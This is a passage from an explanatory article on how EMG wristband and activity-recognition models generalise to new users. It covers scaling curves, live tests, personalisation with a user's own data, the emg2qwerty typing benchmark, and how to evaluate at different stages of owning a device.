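The gesture error counts only gestures that the model detected but confused with another, so it leaves out those the model missed.

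Handwriting error was still falling at 6,527 people, but more slowly. Doubling the training group from 25 to 50 people removes about 9.5 percentage points of error, while doubling it from 6,527 would remove about 1.3. If the curve kept its shape, halving the error at 6,527 people would take about 156,000 people. Meta says the algorithms in the band it sells with its Ray-Ban Display glasses drew on data from nearly 200,000 participants. The curve also has a floor of 2.1% error that adding people would never remove, but that figure is extrapolated far beyond the data.

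The wrist model's fitted error fell only from about 11.0 to 10.2 degrees per second as the training group grew from 20 to 130 people.

These curves are better evidence on the value of recruiting more people than the near-zero correlation Burzer and colleagues found across datasets, because here only the sizes of the training group and the model changed. But each person also added about 75 minutes of handwriting, so the curves don't show how much of the benefit comes from having more people rather than more data.

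Training on a larger variety of people also seems to change what a network learns. Kaifosh and Reardon examined the gesture network's features for 50 people outside its training data. From one layer to the next, the gesture explained a growing share of the variation in the features, while the person and the position of the band did not become more prominent, even though the network was trained without an adversary that penalised identity. The features may still contain information about identity, and testing for it would take an identity probe.

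### Live use by newcomers

Users see the band's output and adjust, so errors on recordings don't show whether people can use it. Kaifosh and Reardon therefore ran live tests with people who had no meaningful experience with the model they were using.

| Task | People | Wristband | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor to a target | 17 | 1.51 seconds | 0.68 seconds with a trackpad |
| Gestures completed per second | 24 | 0.88 | 1.45 with a game controller |
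| Writing, words per minute | 20 | 20.9 | 25.1 writing with a finger, without the band |

Everyone completed every trial, though more slowly than with the ordinary method. The band detected the correct gesture 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the gesture.

About 80% of the newcomers in the handwriting task needed coaching during practice, mostly to write faster and more smoothly, because the model often failed to respond to slow, separate letters. In the cursor task, each user first bent their wrist quickly back and forth to set the range of speeds. This is a short calibration, even though the model had no data from these users. The results therefore describe new users after a few minutes of guided practice.

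### Twenty minutes of the owner's handwriting

Kaifosh and Reardon then tested the handwriting model on 40 people who were not in its training data. For each person, they continued training the model on 1 to 20 minutes of that person's writing and tested it on three other sessions from the same person. This evaluation is closed-set, but the training and test data share no windows.

With a model pretrained on 6,400 people, 20 minutes of personal data improved median performance by 16%. For the best general model, trained on 6,527 people, the median individual improvement was 8.35%. The two figures probably differ because they are averaged in different ways and because people with high error gained much more than people with low error. Personal data improved results for 88% of the 40 people.

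The gain was much larger when the general model had learned from few people. For a model pretrained on 25 people, 20 minutes of the user's own data improved accuracy as much as 14,000 extra minutes from other people. For a model pretrained on 200 people, only about one minute of the user's data matched those 14,000 minutes.

Personalising also usually made the model worse for other people. A model tuned to one person and tested on another beat the general model in only 7% of pairs, and error typically rose by about 9%. A shared device would therefore have to identify its wearer or use the general model for guests.

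### Typing without a general model that works

Personal data matter far more when a model is trained on fewer people. For *emg2qwerty*, 108 touch typists typed on an ordinary keyboard with a band on each wrist. Sivakumar and colleagues trained a general model on 100 of them and kept eight for testing. They then trained a personal model on some of each test typist's sessions, either from scratch or starting from the general model, and tested it on that typist's other sessions. The typists took the bands off between sessions.

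Hadidi and colleagues later improved the result on the same eight people. The table gives the average character error rate with and without a language model, which corrects the output using common letter sequences.

| Model | Without language model | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| General, 100 other typists | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Personal, from scratch | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| General, then personal | 11.3% | 7.0% |
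| SplashNet, other typists only | 44.8% | 35.7% |
| SplashNet, then personal | 12.4% | 5.5% |

Sivakumar and colleagues consider a model usable at an error of about 10% or less. Neither general model comes close for a new typist, but both are usable after adaptation when combined with the language model. Meta says the adaptation takes about half an hour of typing. The test typists may have supplied more, since an average participant recorded ten sessions of 18 minutes and the researchers held back four sessions from each test typist.

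This benchmark also helps separate the effect of a new person from that of a new session. Hadidi and colleagues report that the original general model had an error of 22.5% on the typists it was trained on, apparently measured on two sessions per person held out from training. Its error on new typists was 55.4%. Both groups had put the bands on afresh, so most of the 33-point difference must come from the person. The 22.5% figure is slightly optimistic because the original researchers used those sessions to choose between versions of the model.

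Part of the personal difference can be corrected without labels. Hadidi and colleagues rescaled each feature using its average and spread so far in the session:

rescaled value = (value − running average) / running standard deviation

With this step, error on new typists fell from 47.2% to 39.2%. The user doesn't need to set anything up, because the averages update as the person types.

Another change was to hide more than half of the input, on average, during training, so that the network would rely on small groups of channels that more people share. Without the rescaling, this lowered error on new typists from 47.2% to 42.6% but raised error after personal training from 6.9% to 7.5%. With the rescaling, it no longer raised error after personal training. The choice of design therefore depends on whether the product will serve new users or people who have trained it on their own typing.

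### When the owner's own data are enough

If a device's owner will train it before use, the test should measure how well it works on that owner's future recordings rather than on strangers'. Little's statistical defence of testing on the same people holds in this setting, provided that the test recordings differ from the training recordings as future ones will. They should therefore come from a later day and share no windows with the training data. Dong and colleagues' two-minute Wi-Fi calibration did not meet these conditions, because they tested on the same recordings.

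Scheurer, Tedesco and colleagues (2019), in *Subject-dependent and -independent human activity recognition with person-specific and -independent models*, asked whether a personal model or a general one works better for known users. They tested four kinds of classifier on eight motion-sensor datasets of 4 to 17 people each. For a known user, the general model trained on everyone's data, including that user's, while the personal model trained only on that user's. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the best classifier on four of the datasets.

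| Dataset | Personal model, its owner | General model, known user | General model, new user | Personal model, someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSION (walking, stairs, cycling and others) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| REALWORLD (climbing, lying, jumping and others) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| SAFESENS (17 activities, including crawling) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| UTSMOKE (smoking, eating, drinking and others) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

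Across all datasets and classifiers, personal models did 3.5% better than general ones on known users, while general models did 13.9% better on new users. In the table, the personal model had its largest advantage on UTSMOKE and none on FUSION, where the general model was already very accurate. Scheurer and colleagues found the same tendency overall. It also matches Meta's results, in which personal handwriting data helped less as the training group grew.

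Adding other people's data can make a model less accurate. In the invented example with walking and stairs, some people's averages were the reverse of everyone else's. A general model with no information about who is wearing the sensor has to fit both patterns, while a personal model only has to fit the wearer's own.

The results from Scheurer and colleagues probably overstate the advantage of personal models somewhat. They cut recordings into 15-second pieces and held out whole pieces, which prevents shared readings but leaves the test piece next to training pieces from the same recording. A personal model could therefore benefit from the exact position of the sensor that day. Scheurer and colleagues also describe a 2004 experiment by Bao and Intille that is less open to this objection, because it trained models on laboratory recordings and tested them on more natural ones. Models trained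 on one person's data reached 77.3% accuracy on that person, against 73% for a model trained on five others. The experiment tested only three people, so the difference is weak evidence that personal models are better.

The typing benchmark has the clearest case of a small personal dataset beating a large general one. A model trained on about 320 hours of recordings from 100 typists got more than half the characters wrong for a new typist. A model trained from scratch on that typist's own data, probably a few hours of it, got 15.4% wrong. Training the general model further on the personal data did better still, so other people's recordings were useful but could not replace the typist's own.

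### First day, after setup and months later

The three stages of owning such a device need different tests. For each stage the benchmark covers, the last column gives SplashNet's error with the language model.

| Stage | Training data | Test data | Typing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer's first day | Other people only | People absent from training | 35.7% |
| An owner after setup | Other people, plus the owner's setup recordings | The owner's other sessions, with the device put on again | 5.5% |
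| An owner months later | The same | The owner's recordings from months after setup | Not measured |

A wristband's score after setup also depends on how much labelled data its owner supplied, so researchers should test with an amount that owners would be willing to supply.

The last row has no published figure for Meta's band. In Kaifosh and Reardon's study, participants repositioned the band between sessions within a single day, so the personalised handwriting scores account for changes in the band's position but not for months of change in the owner's body and habits. To measure the effect of those longer-term changes, researchers would have to retest the same people after several months without further training the model. If the error had risen towards the first-day figure, owners would need to repeat the setup from time to time.
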